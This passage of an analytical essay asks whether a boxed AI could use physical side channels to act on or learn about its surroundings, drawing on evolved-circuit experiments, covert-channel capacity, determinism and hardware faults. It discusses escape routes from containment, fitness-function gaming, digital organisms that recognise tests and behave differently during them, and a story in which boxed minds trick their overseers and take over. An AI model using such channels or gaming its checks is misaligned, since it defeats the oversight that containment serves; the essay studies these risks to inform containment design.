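A real chip uses far more power than Landauer's limit requires. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives an unofficial rating of 2,300 watts for one Rubin chip. This is plausible, since NVIDIA's own plans put 40,000 of them in a 100-megawatt site, or 2,500 watts per chip including its share of the site's other power use. At its peak, the chip performs 35 quadrillion operations per second on four-bit numbers. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* estimates that an operation on N-bit numbers loses between N and N log N bits, or four to eight bits here.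 Erasing that many bits per operation at Landauer's limit would take less than a thousandth of a watt.

Most of the other 2,300 watts goes to making bits reliable and moving them around. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical minimum for dependable digital logic at about 100 kT per switching event, well over a hundred times Landauer's limit. Fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5 trillionths of a joule, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), which is more than a billion times the limit. Landauer's limit therefore guarantees only a very small disturbance. The much larger disturbance in practice comes from how the hardware is engineered, and more efficient hardware could reduce it.

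The large disturbance depends on the data as well as the program. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) had an NVIDIA A100 chip multiply large tables of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. They kept the program and table size fixed and changed only the numbers. The chip drew about 239 watts when every entry in a table was identical and 398 watts when the entries were random. A circuit uses energy mainly when its inputs change, and random numbers flip more bits from one step to the next.

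On an ordinary 64-core processor the effect was smaller, 158 watts against 188, but the running time was almost unchanged. This is direct evidence for premise 2, because someone who knew only the program, the size of its input and its running time could not have detected the 30-watt difference.

### From states that exist to states that matter

A defender of boxing can reply that nearly all of the 7 × 10²² bits in a gram of silicon are random heat, which no program controls. A program could not even read them. A device that read a trillion of them per second would need more than 2,000 years to go through the gram once, and the atoms would have moved long before it finished. To see how much this objection settles, it helps to separate four sets of states, each contained in the one before:

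- **States that exist** are all the physical arrangements the substrate could be in.
- **Influenced states** differ measurably depending on what the computer is computing.
- **Steerable states** are influenced states that the system could set as it chose, with a predictable result.
- **Outwardly effective states** are steerable states that also change something outside the box.

Only measurable influence counts here. Warming one corner of a chip disturbs the motion of every atom in it, so without this requirement a computation would count as influencing almost everything. Most of that influence is lost in the atoms' existing random motion.

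The set of states a program can influence is far smaller, as a rough estimate shows. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, according to NVIDIA, and its memory has at least 2.3 trillion cells if each holds one bit. Suppose, generously, that the computation influences a separate voltage or charge in every transistor and memory cell, and that each has about a thousand distinguishable levels, or ten bits. The total is then 2.6 × 10¹³ bits, over two billion times less than the entropy of one gram of silicon. This estimate leaves out fields, vibrations and perhaps other physical quantities, but even if including them multiplied the total by a thousand, it would still be over two million times less than the entropy of that gram.

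Steering is harder still. When you breathe out, you move about ten thousand billion billion molecules, but you can choose only roughly when, how hard and in which direction. Similarly, a program that makes a chip work harder warms trillions of components together but can't choose what each atom does. Bhalachandra and colleagues did change a chip's total power predictably by choosing its inputs, but total power is a single number, and they could check the result with the machine's built-in sensors.

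Some effects reach the outside without the AI steering them. Chips that are training a large model alternate between heavy calculation, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this rhythm in a whole site's electricity use. The rhythm's frequency depends on engineers' choices, such as the size of the model and the layout of the machines, and it drifts when chips overheat or network links become congested. Because the AI doesn't steer the rhythm, it is a side channel rather than a covert channel.

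The number of physical states a computer has therefore doesn't show how many of them can affect anything outside it. By CODATA's figures, quartz, the main ingredient of most sand, has about 7.2 × 10²² bits of entropy per gram, slightly more than silicon, yet sand doesn't need to be boxed. A switch has only one bit that matters, but if it opens the door of the locked room, that bit is more dangerous than all the heat in the building. To argue from the 7 × 10²² bits to the danger of a boxed AI, one must also show that the AI can steer some of those states and that they have effects outside the box.

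The objection about random heat doesn't show that the box is secure either. A system doesn't need to control individual atoms if it can control an average over many of them. Fans respond to temperature, which is such an average, and the person in the corridor hears them. But designers are most likely to measure and restrict averages like temperature and total power. The argument against boxing is therefore most plausible for effects large enough to stand out from random heat but obscure enough that nobody has measured them. Knowing the entropy of silicon doesn't help us estimate how many such effects exist.

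### Producing text and running code

How much an AI can steer also depends on what its operators let it do with the computer. A language model that only produces text is a very long list of numbers. Ordinary software multiplies tables of these numbers to get a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The model issues no instructions to the hardware. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a technical report on software for training language models, explains that the computer's main processor prepares and submits nearly all of the AI chip's work during training.

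The model's text still has physical effects, because each new token becomes part of the next input and changes the numbers the chip multiplies. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few specialised parts of the network, the text also determines how much work each part receives. A text-only model therefore satisfies premise 2.

*LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of power measurements from AI chips, shows how much of a chip's power draw depends on choices the model doesn't make. When a chip is serving text, more simultaneous requests, longer prompts or a larger model raise its power draw until the chip reaches its limit. After that, extra work makes users wait longer. Operators choose the model and the chip, and users send the prompts. The model controls which words it writes and, within limits, how many.

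Such a system would probably struggle to steer many physical states on purpose. It would have to predict how particular words translate into electrical activity on a particular chip, and it would get no measurement of what happened. A superintelligent system might infer some of this from text about hardware, but it couldn't check its inferences.

A system allowed to run its own code is in a much stronger position because it can choose what the processor does and when, within the operators' restrictions, and observe how long its programs take. If the operators also let it read the machine's temperature and power sensors, it can compare what it expected with what happened and correct its mistakes. That feedback could let it steer some states that it could otherwise only influence.

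This is an ordinary permission to give an AI. NVIDIA says it designed Rubin partly for systems that alternate between reasoning and using software tools. Designers can withhold code execution and sensor readings from a boxed system, but that makes it less useful for programming and research. If they allow both, the system can search by trial and error, as evolutionary searches have done on hardware whose designers had ignored some of its physics.

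## Circuits that used physics their designers had left out

Two of these searches, both by researchers at the University of Sussex, come up often in arguments about boxing. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a computer search for a circuit that could tell two tones apart. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for a circuit that would produce a steady rhythm, in which some of the circuits found picked up radio signals instead. These experiments are the best support for premise 4, that a system could find effects missing from its designers' list, though many retellings exaggerate them.

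### How an evolutionary algorithm works

Both experiments used an evolutionary algorithm, a search method modelled on breeding. It works roughly like this:

1. Describe each candidate design as a string of numbers, for example the position of every switch in a circuit.
2. Fill a population with random strings.
3. Test every candidate and score it with a fitness function, a formula that measures how well it does the task.
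4. Pick parents from the population, favouring high scores.
5. Produce the next generation by swapping sections between the parents' strings and changing a few numbers at random.
6. Return to step 3, and stop when a candidate is good enough.

The procedure needs no theory of how the design works. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares it to horse breeding, in which a breeder can get faster horses by always mating the fastest ones, without knowing any anatomy.

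Researchers usually carry out step 3 in a simulation, which is quicker. But a simulation includes only the physics its programmer put in, so the search can't find circuits that rely on anything else. Thompson and Layzell tested every candidate on real hardware, so their search could also find circuits that used physical effects nobody had thought of.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a user can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. The chip had a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and he used only a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell could perform a simple logical operation on signals from its four neighbours and pass the result on. A string of 1,800 bits specified what the 100 cells did and how they connected, so there were more than 10⁵⁴¹ possible settings.

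The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz electrical wave from a 10-kilohertz one by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the input, or a few external components, would have made this easy, but Thompson allowed neither. The slower wave takes a millisecond to repeat, at least 200,000 times as long as a cell takes to respond, so the circuit had to measure long intervals with very fast parts. He reports that many people thought this would be impossible.

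The population contained 50 circuits. To score each circuit, the equipment fed it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and compared its average output voltage for the two tones. A bigger difference earned a higher score. The best circuit passed to the next generation unchanged, and the other 49 places went to offspring with an average of 2.7 random changes each.

The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts whatever its input, and scored slightly above zero only because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input. By generation 1,100, it gave an almost steady 5 volts for the slow tone but still copied the fast one. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and Thompson ran the search to generation 5,000 without further change. The search tested about 250,000 candidates at five seconds each, which took two to three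 weeks.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced the wiring and discarded everything with no connected path to the output, which left about half the circuit. He also had a program hold the output of one cell after another constant, undoing the change whenever performance suffered. This showed that the circuit needed only 32 cells. A few of these had no connected path to the output, so according to the wiring diagram, holding them constant should have made no difference.

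He suggested that these cells affected their immediate neighbours through the power wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which. In his later tests, the circuit seemed completely inactive while its input was high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input dropping it responded correctly to how long the pulse had lasted. Bird and Layzell mention stray capacitance, a small unintended ability to store charge, as a possible explanation.

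The search had found a circuit that didn't behave purely digitally. Without a clock to give each gate time to settle at a 0 or a 1, the circuit could depend on in-between voltages and exact delays. Thompson explains that a human designer has to divide a circuit into parts and restrict how they interact, because nobody could solve the equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. His search didn't require solving any equations, so those restrictions weren't necessary.

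Retellings tend to exaggerate how fragile the circuit was. According to Lehman and colleagues, it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab. Thompson reported that it worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C it had experienced during the search. Outside that range, which he tested with a 60-watt light bulb and by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the output for one tone was wrong a small fraction of the time. According to the website Damn Interesting (2007), disabling any one of five unconnected cells destroyed the circuit's ability to tell the tones apart. Thompson found that disabling one of those in the top-left corner only added stray pulses or a short delay. Disabling one other cell, which two of the circuit's working connections also passed through, did cause severe damage.

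The circuit depended on its particular piece of silicon, though less than people often suppose. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but a different member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. Performance fully recovered after 100 more generations. The original circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

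### The evolved radio

Layzell's evolvable motherboard was a board with switches that a computer could set to connect the components plugged into it. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) gives the number of switches as about 1,500. For this experiment the components were ten transistors, and the goal was a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls steadily. Engineers usually set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. Layzell wanted to know whether a search could produce an oscillator without capacitors.

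Random networks of transistors rarely oscillate, so in preliminary trials the search had no oscillation to improve on. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise. The search then produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency in 10 of 20 runs.

Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope, which displays voltage over time, showed that their signals were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. The fitness test sampled the output for only two milliseconds, and the signals were stable enough over that time to earn a good score. Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs in the laboratory.

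A circuit needs an aerial and a very sensitive input to receive radio waves. The metal tracks printed on the board could serve as the aerial, and one of the open switches could provide the input. Bird and Layzell confirmed the sensitivity by bringing a hand close to the circuits. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, this raised the output voltage, which fell again if the person was earthed. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) quotes a press report that "exhaustive testing" had identified a long track as the antenna. Bird and Layzell's paper says only that it "seems" the circuits had amplified radio signals, and it describes no test with the PCs switched off. The explanation is therefore an inference, though probably a correct one.

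*Superintelligence Now!*, an essay in the online magazine How We Get To Next, describes the result as a reliable wave, more or less indistinguishable from an engineer-designed oscillator's. Bird and Layzell describe a poor signal that did well on a short test with a generous scoring rule. The search had found a weakness in the fitness function as well as an unexpected use for the board.

Two less famous results are arguably better evidence that designers overlook things. In earlier experiments, some of Layzell's circuits worked only while the oscilloscope he was using to observe them was plugged in, because a tiny current flowed through the oscilloscope. Other circuits oscillated until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even though the laboratory had good power supplies and extensive filtering. When Layzell reloaded the same settings, these circuits worked whether the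 iron was on or off, but they failed if he set the switches in a different order. They apparently relied on some initial condition, such as a leftover charge, that only one order produced. Few people listing a circuit's parts would include a soldering iron on another bench or the order in which a computer set the switches.

Layzell could not fully explain his successful oscillators either. When he replaced their transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. When he simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance he expected the real ones to have, they did not oscillate.

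Bird and Layzell concluded that a search like theirs could exploit "any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behaviour", including those of the surroundings. That claim is much broader than a handful of circuits can support. They argue more convincingly that a simulation can't reveal an influence its programmer never considered, because the programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences the simulated circuit can respond to. Testing an AI box only in simulation would have the same limitation.

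Radio engineers already knew that a strip of metal can act as an aerial. *AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 collection that retells the story, says that a human programmer "would never have thought to model" such properties, which may well be true of programmers. In Yudkowsky's terms, the case is one of weak uncontainability, since the effect was missing from the list but people understood it once they looked. Thompson's circuit went unexplained for longer, though nobody has suggested that it used unknown laws of physics.

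Bird and Layzell knew of one earlier device that had made its own sensor. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask passed current between electrodes in a dish of iron salts, where threads of metal grew and dissolved depending on how the current flowed. He rewarded useful behaviour with more current. He could train the dish in about half a day to tell a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one, although he had not given it any part designed to detect sound. He also grew a system that detected magnetism.

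### How common such surprises are

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers in digital evolution for stories of results that had surprised them, received 90 and published 32. Most concern software. In one, researchers used an evolutionary search to repair faulty programs and scored each candidate by how closely its output matched a file of correct answers. One candidate deleted the file, which gave it and the other candidates perfect scores. In another, physicists used a search to find low-energy arrangements of carbon, and it placed every atom at the same point. After they corrected their model to forbid this, the search returned an arrangement that broke a different physical law.

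The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that had sped up. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves during it. When he made the test look like their normal environment, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some passed. His next fix, tracking copying rates across whole lineages, worked.

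A collection of this kind can't show how often such things happen. Its editors call it a "greatest hits" selection, and people don't submit stories about searches that did what everyone expected. Most of the loopholes were also mistakes in code or scoring rules rather than neglected physics. But the stories fit the prediction that designers' lists tend to be incomplete, and that closing one gap often reveals another. They also show researchers catching up after a few attempts. The operators of a box could do the same only if the failures along the way were harmless and they noticed them.

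Other groups have repeated this kind of work on hardware. The review *Evolution in Materio* credits Thompson as the first to point out that evolution exploited the physics of the gates and describes a later tone discriminator very similar to his.

### Training physical systems on purpose

Researchers now try to use such physics deliberately. In a physical neural network, a material does part of the calculation that a digital chip would otherwise do. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026) surveys versions that use light, DNA, fluids, elastic structures and living tissue. An elastic network, for example, settles by itself into a low-energy shape. If its builders arrange for that shape to represent the solution to a problem, the network solves the problem by settling.

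The difficult part is training, which means adjusting the material until it gives the right outputs. One method is to train a computer model of the device and copy the model's settings to the device. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Training of Physical Neural Networks*, warn that such models may omit noise, misalignment and flaws in the material, so settings that work in the model can fail on the device. Layzell's simulation had the same problem.

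Another method, physics-aware training, measures what the real device does and uses the model only to estimate which adjustments would improve it. The model can be fairly crude because the adjustments only have to be roughly right. Momeni and colleagues report that the method has worked on optical, mechanical and electronic systems, and that it scales better than searches without such estimates. *Backpropagation-free Training of Deep Physical Neural Networks* (2023) proposes a method that needs no model of the device. In other designs, the physical system helps produce the signal that guides its training. *Unifying Physical Backpropagation* (2026) brings these designs into one mathematical framework. Fischer and colleagues note that some researchers still use evolutionary search when estimates of which adjustments would help are unavailable or unreliable.

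This work supports premise 4 in a way that the Sussex experiments could not, because a superintelligent system would have a rough theory of its hardware instead of searching blindly. Physics-aware training suggests that such a theory, combined with good measurements, is enough to steer a system that nobody can model exactly. But the researchers chose devices they could adjust and attached instruments to read them. Ordinary AI chips are much less promising because engineers designed them to suppress the effects that physical neural networks depend on. In 2024, Momeni and colleagues still described the field as a niche with small laboratory demonstrations.

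### From the workbench to the locked room

A program can use physical effects that its hardware's specification leaves out. In the Sussex experiments, searches with no knowledge of physics found such effects within weeks. How We Get To Next goes much further, citing the radio to suggest that attempts to contain a machine smarter than us will "inevitably fail". That doesn't follow, because the searches had advantages that the computer in the locked room may not have.

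Thompson's search had direct control of the hardware because it could change all 1,800 bits that determined how the chip's cells behaved and connected. A program on an ordinary processor can influence voltages and timing through the instructions it runs, but it can't rewire the processor. Designers who wanted to keep a boxed system from rewiring its hardware could leave reconfigurable chips out of the box.

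The searches also received a score for every candidate, and they worked only when that score gave credit for small improvements. Thompson's earlier attempts, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, all failed, and Layzell had to reward noise to get the search started.

A superintelligent system could replace many of these trials with knowledge, but perhaps not the ones that mattered most. It could learn from textbooks that a metal track can act as an aerial, but not how one particular board will behave. Layzell's oscillators changed frequency when he swapped their transistors for others of the same type. Knowledge helps most with effects common to all machines of a kind, which designers are also most likely to know about. To exploit the quirks of its own machine, the system would have to experiment. It might manage this inside the box if it could run code and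 read sensors, but it would need some information from outside to learn whether it had changed anything in the corridor.

Bird and Layzell's evolved radio received signals but, as far as anyone noticed, sent none. Yudkowsky's imagined chess player would also have to transmit, because it uses its circuits to get onto a wireless network. The evolved circuits picked up radio waves that ordinary PCs nearby gave off as a side effect of running. Nobody had chosen this input channel, and the device had no part that anyone would have called a sensor.

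Neither system was in a box or trying to leave one. Each search only raised a score, and nobody had put up a barrier to stop it from using its surroundings. The closest thing to a barrier was the filtering on Layzell's power supply, which did not stop one of his circuits from depending on the soldering iron. But engineers build such filters to keep equipment working normally, which requires far less than blocking every trace of a disturbance.

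## What can leave a sealed computer and what can enter it

Some trace of a disturbance nearly always gets through the wall of a box. Security researchers have found that ordinary computers leak information about their work through sound, heat, electromagnetic fields and other physical emissions. Software on a machine with no network connection can use some of these emissions to send data covertly, so an air gap alone doesn't seal a computer. In the published demonstrations, however, the researchers normally placed a receiver nearby beforehand and set it up to recognise that particular signal. Premise 5, that some effects reach a receiver outside the box, therefore depends on how much information could cross the wall and whether anything outside would respond to it.

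### How much a faint signal can carry

The mathematician Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s that noise limits how fast any channel can carry information. In the standard case, where the noise is random and equally strong at every frequency in use, the limit is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the channel's capacity in bits per second, and B is its bandwidth, the range of frequencies it uses, in hertz. S is the power of the signal at the receiver, and N is the power of the noise there. A designer can use this formula without guessing what code a boxed system might invent, because no code can reliably send data faster than C.

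Suppose a faint emission uses a band of 1,000 hertz and is as strong as the noise one metre away. Its capacity there is 1,000 bits per second. In open space the power of a signal falls with the square of the distance, so at ten metres the signal-to-noise ratio is one hundredth and the capacity is about 14 bits per second. Adding a shield that lets through a thousandth of the power reduces the capacity at ten metres to 0.014 bits per second, or about one bit every 70 seconds.

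The same shield does much less against a strong signal. If the signal starts out a million times stronger than the noise, the shield only halves the capacity, from about 20,000 bits per second to 10,000, because capacity depends on the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. Shielding helps most once the signal is below the noise. A sender can't overcome this by spreading the signal over more frequencies, since a wider band also lets in more noise. The capacity never exceeds about 1.44 S/N₀ bits per second at any bandwidth, where S is the signal power and N₀ is the noise power per hertz.

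The capacity of a leak never quite reaches zero. Even 0.014 bits per second adds up to about 57 kilobytes in a year, enough for some ten thousand words of English, so a cap on the rate doesn't limit the total unless the machine's running time is also limited. The designers also need separate figures for each kind of emission, because a metal enclosure that stops radio waves may let sound through. They have to assume that the receiver is in the best possible place, which may be closer or quieter than the corridor where they took their measurements.

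Security officials have long tolerated slow leaks. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the criteria that the US Department of Defense used in the 1980s to judge secure computers, called a rate above 100 bits per second "high" because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considered channels below one bit per second acceptable in most settings, but asked that systems be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. Slow leaks were tolerated because slowing a covert channel often slows the computer for its legitimate users as well.

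A channel that carries one bit per second can leak 3.9 megabytes in a year, more text than *War and Peace*, and a 256-bit encryption key in under five minutes. The officials accepted such rates for systems in which the harm from a leak grew mostly with how much secret material got out. The rate is a poorer guide to harm for an AI box, because a single bit can be enough to open a door.

The current US standard, a security control called *SC-31* from the standards agency NIST, sets no such thresholds. It calls for organisations to identify potential covert channels and estimate the maximum bandwidth of each. NIST doesn't include it in its standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, so even an organisation with a high-impact system may never do this analysis.

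### Receivers that nobody prepared

The 1980s criteria define a covert channel as something that one process writes or signals and another reads or observes. Shannon's formula similarly assumes that the receiver knows the code. A system in the locked room with no accomplice has no such receiver, so it would have to rely on things that already respond to computers for unrelated reasons.

The electricity grid responds to a computer's power use even though no one set it up as a receiver. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 language models, describes tens of thousands of chips raising or lowering their power use at the same moment. The site's demand could suddenly change by tens of megawatts, which strained the grid. But the grid only balances supply and demand and can't decode a message, and the model being trained did not control the swings. The computer in the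 locked room is also far smaller than Meta's site, and even a single Rubin chip drawing 2,300 watts would barely affect a grid.

Monitoring software responds to much smaller effects. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at Meta that collects data from every GPU (the type of chip that does most AI computation) every 5 to 20 seconds and identifies which machine is delaying the others. For some kinds of failure, other software then removes the faulty server automatically. In a data centre like this, a machine's behaviour already changes things outside it, though only in a few ways, such as triggering a restart or an alert to an engineer. The operators of a box will want instruments to watch the machine, but whatever those instruments report to people outside is a channel out of the box.

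People are the most flexible receivers, since they look for patterns and can sometimes read a message without having agreed on a code. But a person who recognizes a message from the machine and decides to act on it is in much the same position as the gatekeeper at the text screen. Someone who only notices that the fans have sped up hasn't received a message. Data can also be stored and read later. Lampson's first kind of leak was storage that another program reads later, and parts that leave the room for repair or resale could carry data out in the same way unless the operators destroy them.

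Premise 5 is therefore weakest for a small machine in an empty room. Many effects would leave the room, but most would reach nothing that responds in a way the system could use. To use a grid or a repair shop, the system must know it is there and be able to predict what it will do, and that knowledge has to come from outside.

### A program that cannot see the room

The AI researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) argued in *Side-channels*, a short post from December 2022, that designers can keep such knowledge out. He accepted that stopping outward leaks is very difficult, because almost everything that happens radiates some information in all directions. But in his view an attacker inside a mathematical function has no physics to use, unlike an attacker outside the computer, who can use any physics, including opening the case and attaching instruments.

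To put his argument in notation, let s₀ be the computer's digital state at the start, consisting of the program and its input, and let F be the rule that turns each state into the next. Then s₁ = F(s₀), s₂ = F(s₁), and so on. Neither F nor s₀ contains the temperature of the room, the date or the person in the corridor. As long as the hardware carries out F correctly, every state will be the same in a warm room as in a cold one, so the program can't tell the two rooms apart. It could learn only what follows from the program and the input, plus perhaps a rough idea of how much computing power its makers have.

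davidad attached two conditions. First, the designers must supply only inputs that would be just as likely in another universe, where octopus minds made of organosilicon had built the AI and atoms obeyed the Bohr model, an early and incorrect picture of the atom. Games of Go that a system plays against itself would pass. He suggested that data from a simple simulation of colliding objects would be more useful for engineering and somewhat riskier. The large collections of web text that developers use to train language models fail completely. Second, the program must run without a clock, a network connection, random numbers or any other source of unpredictable results, on a machine with error-correcting memory. He thought that neither condition holds by default and urged AI laboratories to adopt at least one.

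If both conditions held, the AI could still warm the room but would never find out that it had. The evolutionary searches at Sussex depended on scoring every candidate circuit, and the AI would have no such feedback. Premise 4 would then apply only to effects the system could predict correctly without trying them.

A reader objected that the argument is circular, since a program can learn about its surroundings only if something unpredictable reaches it, and davidad rules that out by assumption. The objection has some merit, because the argument depends almost entirely on the condition "carries out F correctly". But that condition also replaces an endless list of possible channels with one property that people can test. Any inward channel, even an unknown one, has to make some state differ from the one F specifies. Operators can run the same computation twice, on different machines and in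 different weather, and compare the states. If they all match, very little can have come in by any route, unless the same disturbance affected both runs.

AI developers already make comparisons of this kind, but to catch broken hardware. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes immediately repeating any suspicious training step and comparing checksums, short numerical summaries of the results, from each device. Salpekar and colleagues built a fully repeatable version of their training program, which they run on one server at a time. davidad claimed that a laboratory could make all of its training repeatable with no noticeable loss of speed. Google's result partly supports this, but Salpekar and colleagues had to switch off several features that make training faster.

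### Number formats and timing

Other readers pointed out that even a perfectly repeatable program contains clues about the machine it runs on. Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 plus 0.008 rounds to 1.01. The rounding errors in a long sum may therefore reveal that the computer split it among eight processor cores.

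davidad answered that binary numbers and this way of rounding are natural choices that many alien engineers would make too. He wanted to filter out a few special values that different manufacturers handle differently. The objector replied that each small design decision still gives away a few more bits, and that nobody knows how many bits an AI would need.

These clues don't invalidate the argument, because the rounding rules are part of F. The system can learn from them about its own hardware, which is the most useful subject for premise 4. But the rules stay the same however long the program runs, so the system can learn only a limited amount from them, and nothing about the room or the corridor.

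Timing is a bigger problem because it can carry information about the outside into the computer. While training the largest Llama 3 model, Meta noticed that the work went 1 to 2 per cent faster or slower depending on the time of day, because the chips adjust their speed to temperature and midday was hotter. Its engineers noted this only as a curiosity in their performance figures, but a program that could time its own steps on such a machine might in principle tell day from night without any sensor.

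Removing the clock should close this channel, but large AI systems spread their work over many chips. If a program adds up the chips' results in the order they arrive, a temperature change that slightly slows one chip can change the order of the sum, and therefore the rounding, which alters a digit inside the computation. davidad agreed that such concurrency is a more serious concern than the others. He proposes fixing the order in advance, which means that some chips will sometimes have to wait for the rest.

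One reader was not reassured, because security researchers have repeatedly found that programs on ordinary processors could learn things their restrictions should have hidden. Most known attacks of this type need precise timing, so removing clocks would help a great deal. But the reader worried that any remaining unpredictability that varies with elapsed time could act as a crude clock. davidad was confident that a properly repeatable system would have no such unpredictability.

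### What hardware faults let in

Real hardware sometimes gets F wrong. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and a processor with a manufacturing defect can return a wrong answer. davidad replied to this objection with a calculation. He cited a US government study of large computing clusters that put memory faults at between 0.2 and 20 per billion device-hours, and he estimated that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took 1 to 3 million device-hours. The expected number of faults in the whole training run is then between

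(0.2 / 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁶) = 0.0002

and

(20 / 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁶) = 0.06.

An AI in such a run would most likely receive no bits at all through memory faults.

However, the device-hours in the fault rates and in the GPT-3 figure may count different devices. *Memory Errors in Modern Systems* (Sridharan, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2015) defines a device as a single memory chip, and one of the supercomputers in the study had 128 of these chips in every node (one of the separate computers that make up the machine). davidad's figure for GPT-3 presumably counts processors. If the fault rates he cited are per memory chip, and each processor used 40 chips, the expected number of faults rises to between 0.008 and 2.4.

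Newer training runs have also been much larger. Meta trained the biggest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs and counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, over a 54-day period (about 21 million GPU-hours). At davidad's rates, that period would have had between 0.004 and 0.4 memory faults. But *RangeGuard* (2026) reports that memory errors the hardware could not correct caused 72 of the interruptions, or one every 18 hours.

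Even so, few of those 72 errors are likely to have given the model any information, because the hardware detected them and the job stopped. Silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong result without warning, would matter more. Meta attributed six interruptions to it, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) explains that error-correcting memory protects stored data but not arithmetic, so it would not have prevented these interruptions if the errors arose in the processors. davidad recommended strong error correction in software as well as hardware, but his calculation covers only memory.

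Other large developers have had similar experiences:

- Google expected silent corruption to affect its training every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023).
- In the later *Gemini 2.5* run, Google repeated about 0.25 per cent of training steps because it suspected corruption. About 6 per cent of these repeats revealed a real hardware error, which works out at one step in every 6,700.
- On about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 155 interruptions from GPU memory and 37 from silent corruption and other numerical errors. They traced all 37 to seven servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring numbers out of two trillion in the model had suddenly shot up to more than ten million.

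These figures include only the corruption that someone noticed. They also count different things from the studies of memory, whose results vary widely. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) found one serious GPU memory error per 26,093 node-hours, or about one every three years for each node, but left out errors that the hardware had failed to contain. Ferreira, Levy and colleagues, in *Understanding Memory Failures on a Petascale Arm System*, counted 4.37 million corrected errors in less than eight months, about six per node per day, but most nodes had none and eight nodes accounted for more than half. A fault is an underlying defect or event, and an error is a wrong value that results from it, so one bad memory cell can cause thousands of errors. None of them reaches the program as long as the correction works.

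davidad's estimate that an AI would probably see no faults is therefore out of date for the largest runs. His second argument holds up better. Even if a few faults got through, he wrote, they would be about as random as anything can be, and no algorithm can turn the effects of cosmic rays into useful knowledge about life on Earth.

Faults caused by cosmic rays are random, but other faults are less so. Sridharan and colleagues found that more than half of memory faults were permanent, and explain that some faults appear only under conditions such as high temperature. The seven bad servers at Meta failed repeatedly. A program that noticed such a pattern could learn something about the condition of its own hardware. However, Ferreira and colleagues found no strong link between temperature and corrected errors on their machine, so even a program that can see the errors may learn little about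 temperature from them.

davidad said he was prepared to bet the farm that an AI for one narrow task, running under careful conditions, could learn no virology through side channels. He would very probably win. But a boxed system that already knew some physics would need much less than virology. It might only want to know whether its last attempt had worked, which takes one bit. The difficulty is that a random fault doesn't supply that particular bit.

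### The apple and the webcam

A system with no feedback could still try to work everything out beforehand. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that a superintelligent system could manage on very little data. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change in brightness, one every second. People record the changes as bits, and after a month and a half the changes stop, leaving a grid of 4,194,304 bits. A second grid arrives ten years later, and more follow. Physicists gradually realise that the grids are pictures of a world with different physical laws, whose inhabitants are running ours as a simulation. The people eventually learn the aliens' psychology, trick them into granting internet access and take over. All this takes half a billion years for the people and three days for the aliens.

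The people in the story represent the boxed AI, and the moral is that even Einstein used only a tiny part of what his observations could have told him. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity "as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as the one it favoured. He accepts that data can reveal only so much. One more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and a bit that has no correlation with something gives no information about it. But he argues that this limit is far beyond anything people achieve. Twenty well-chosen bits would be enough to single out one possibility in a million.

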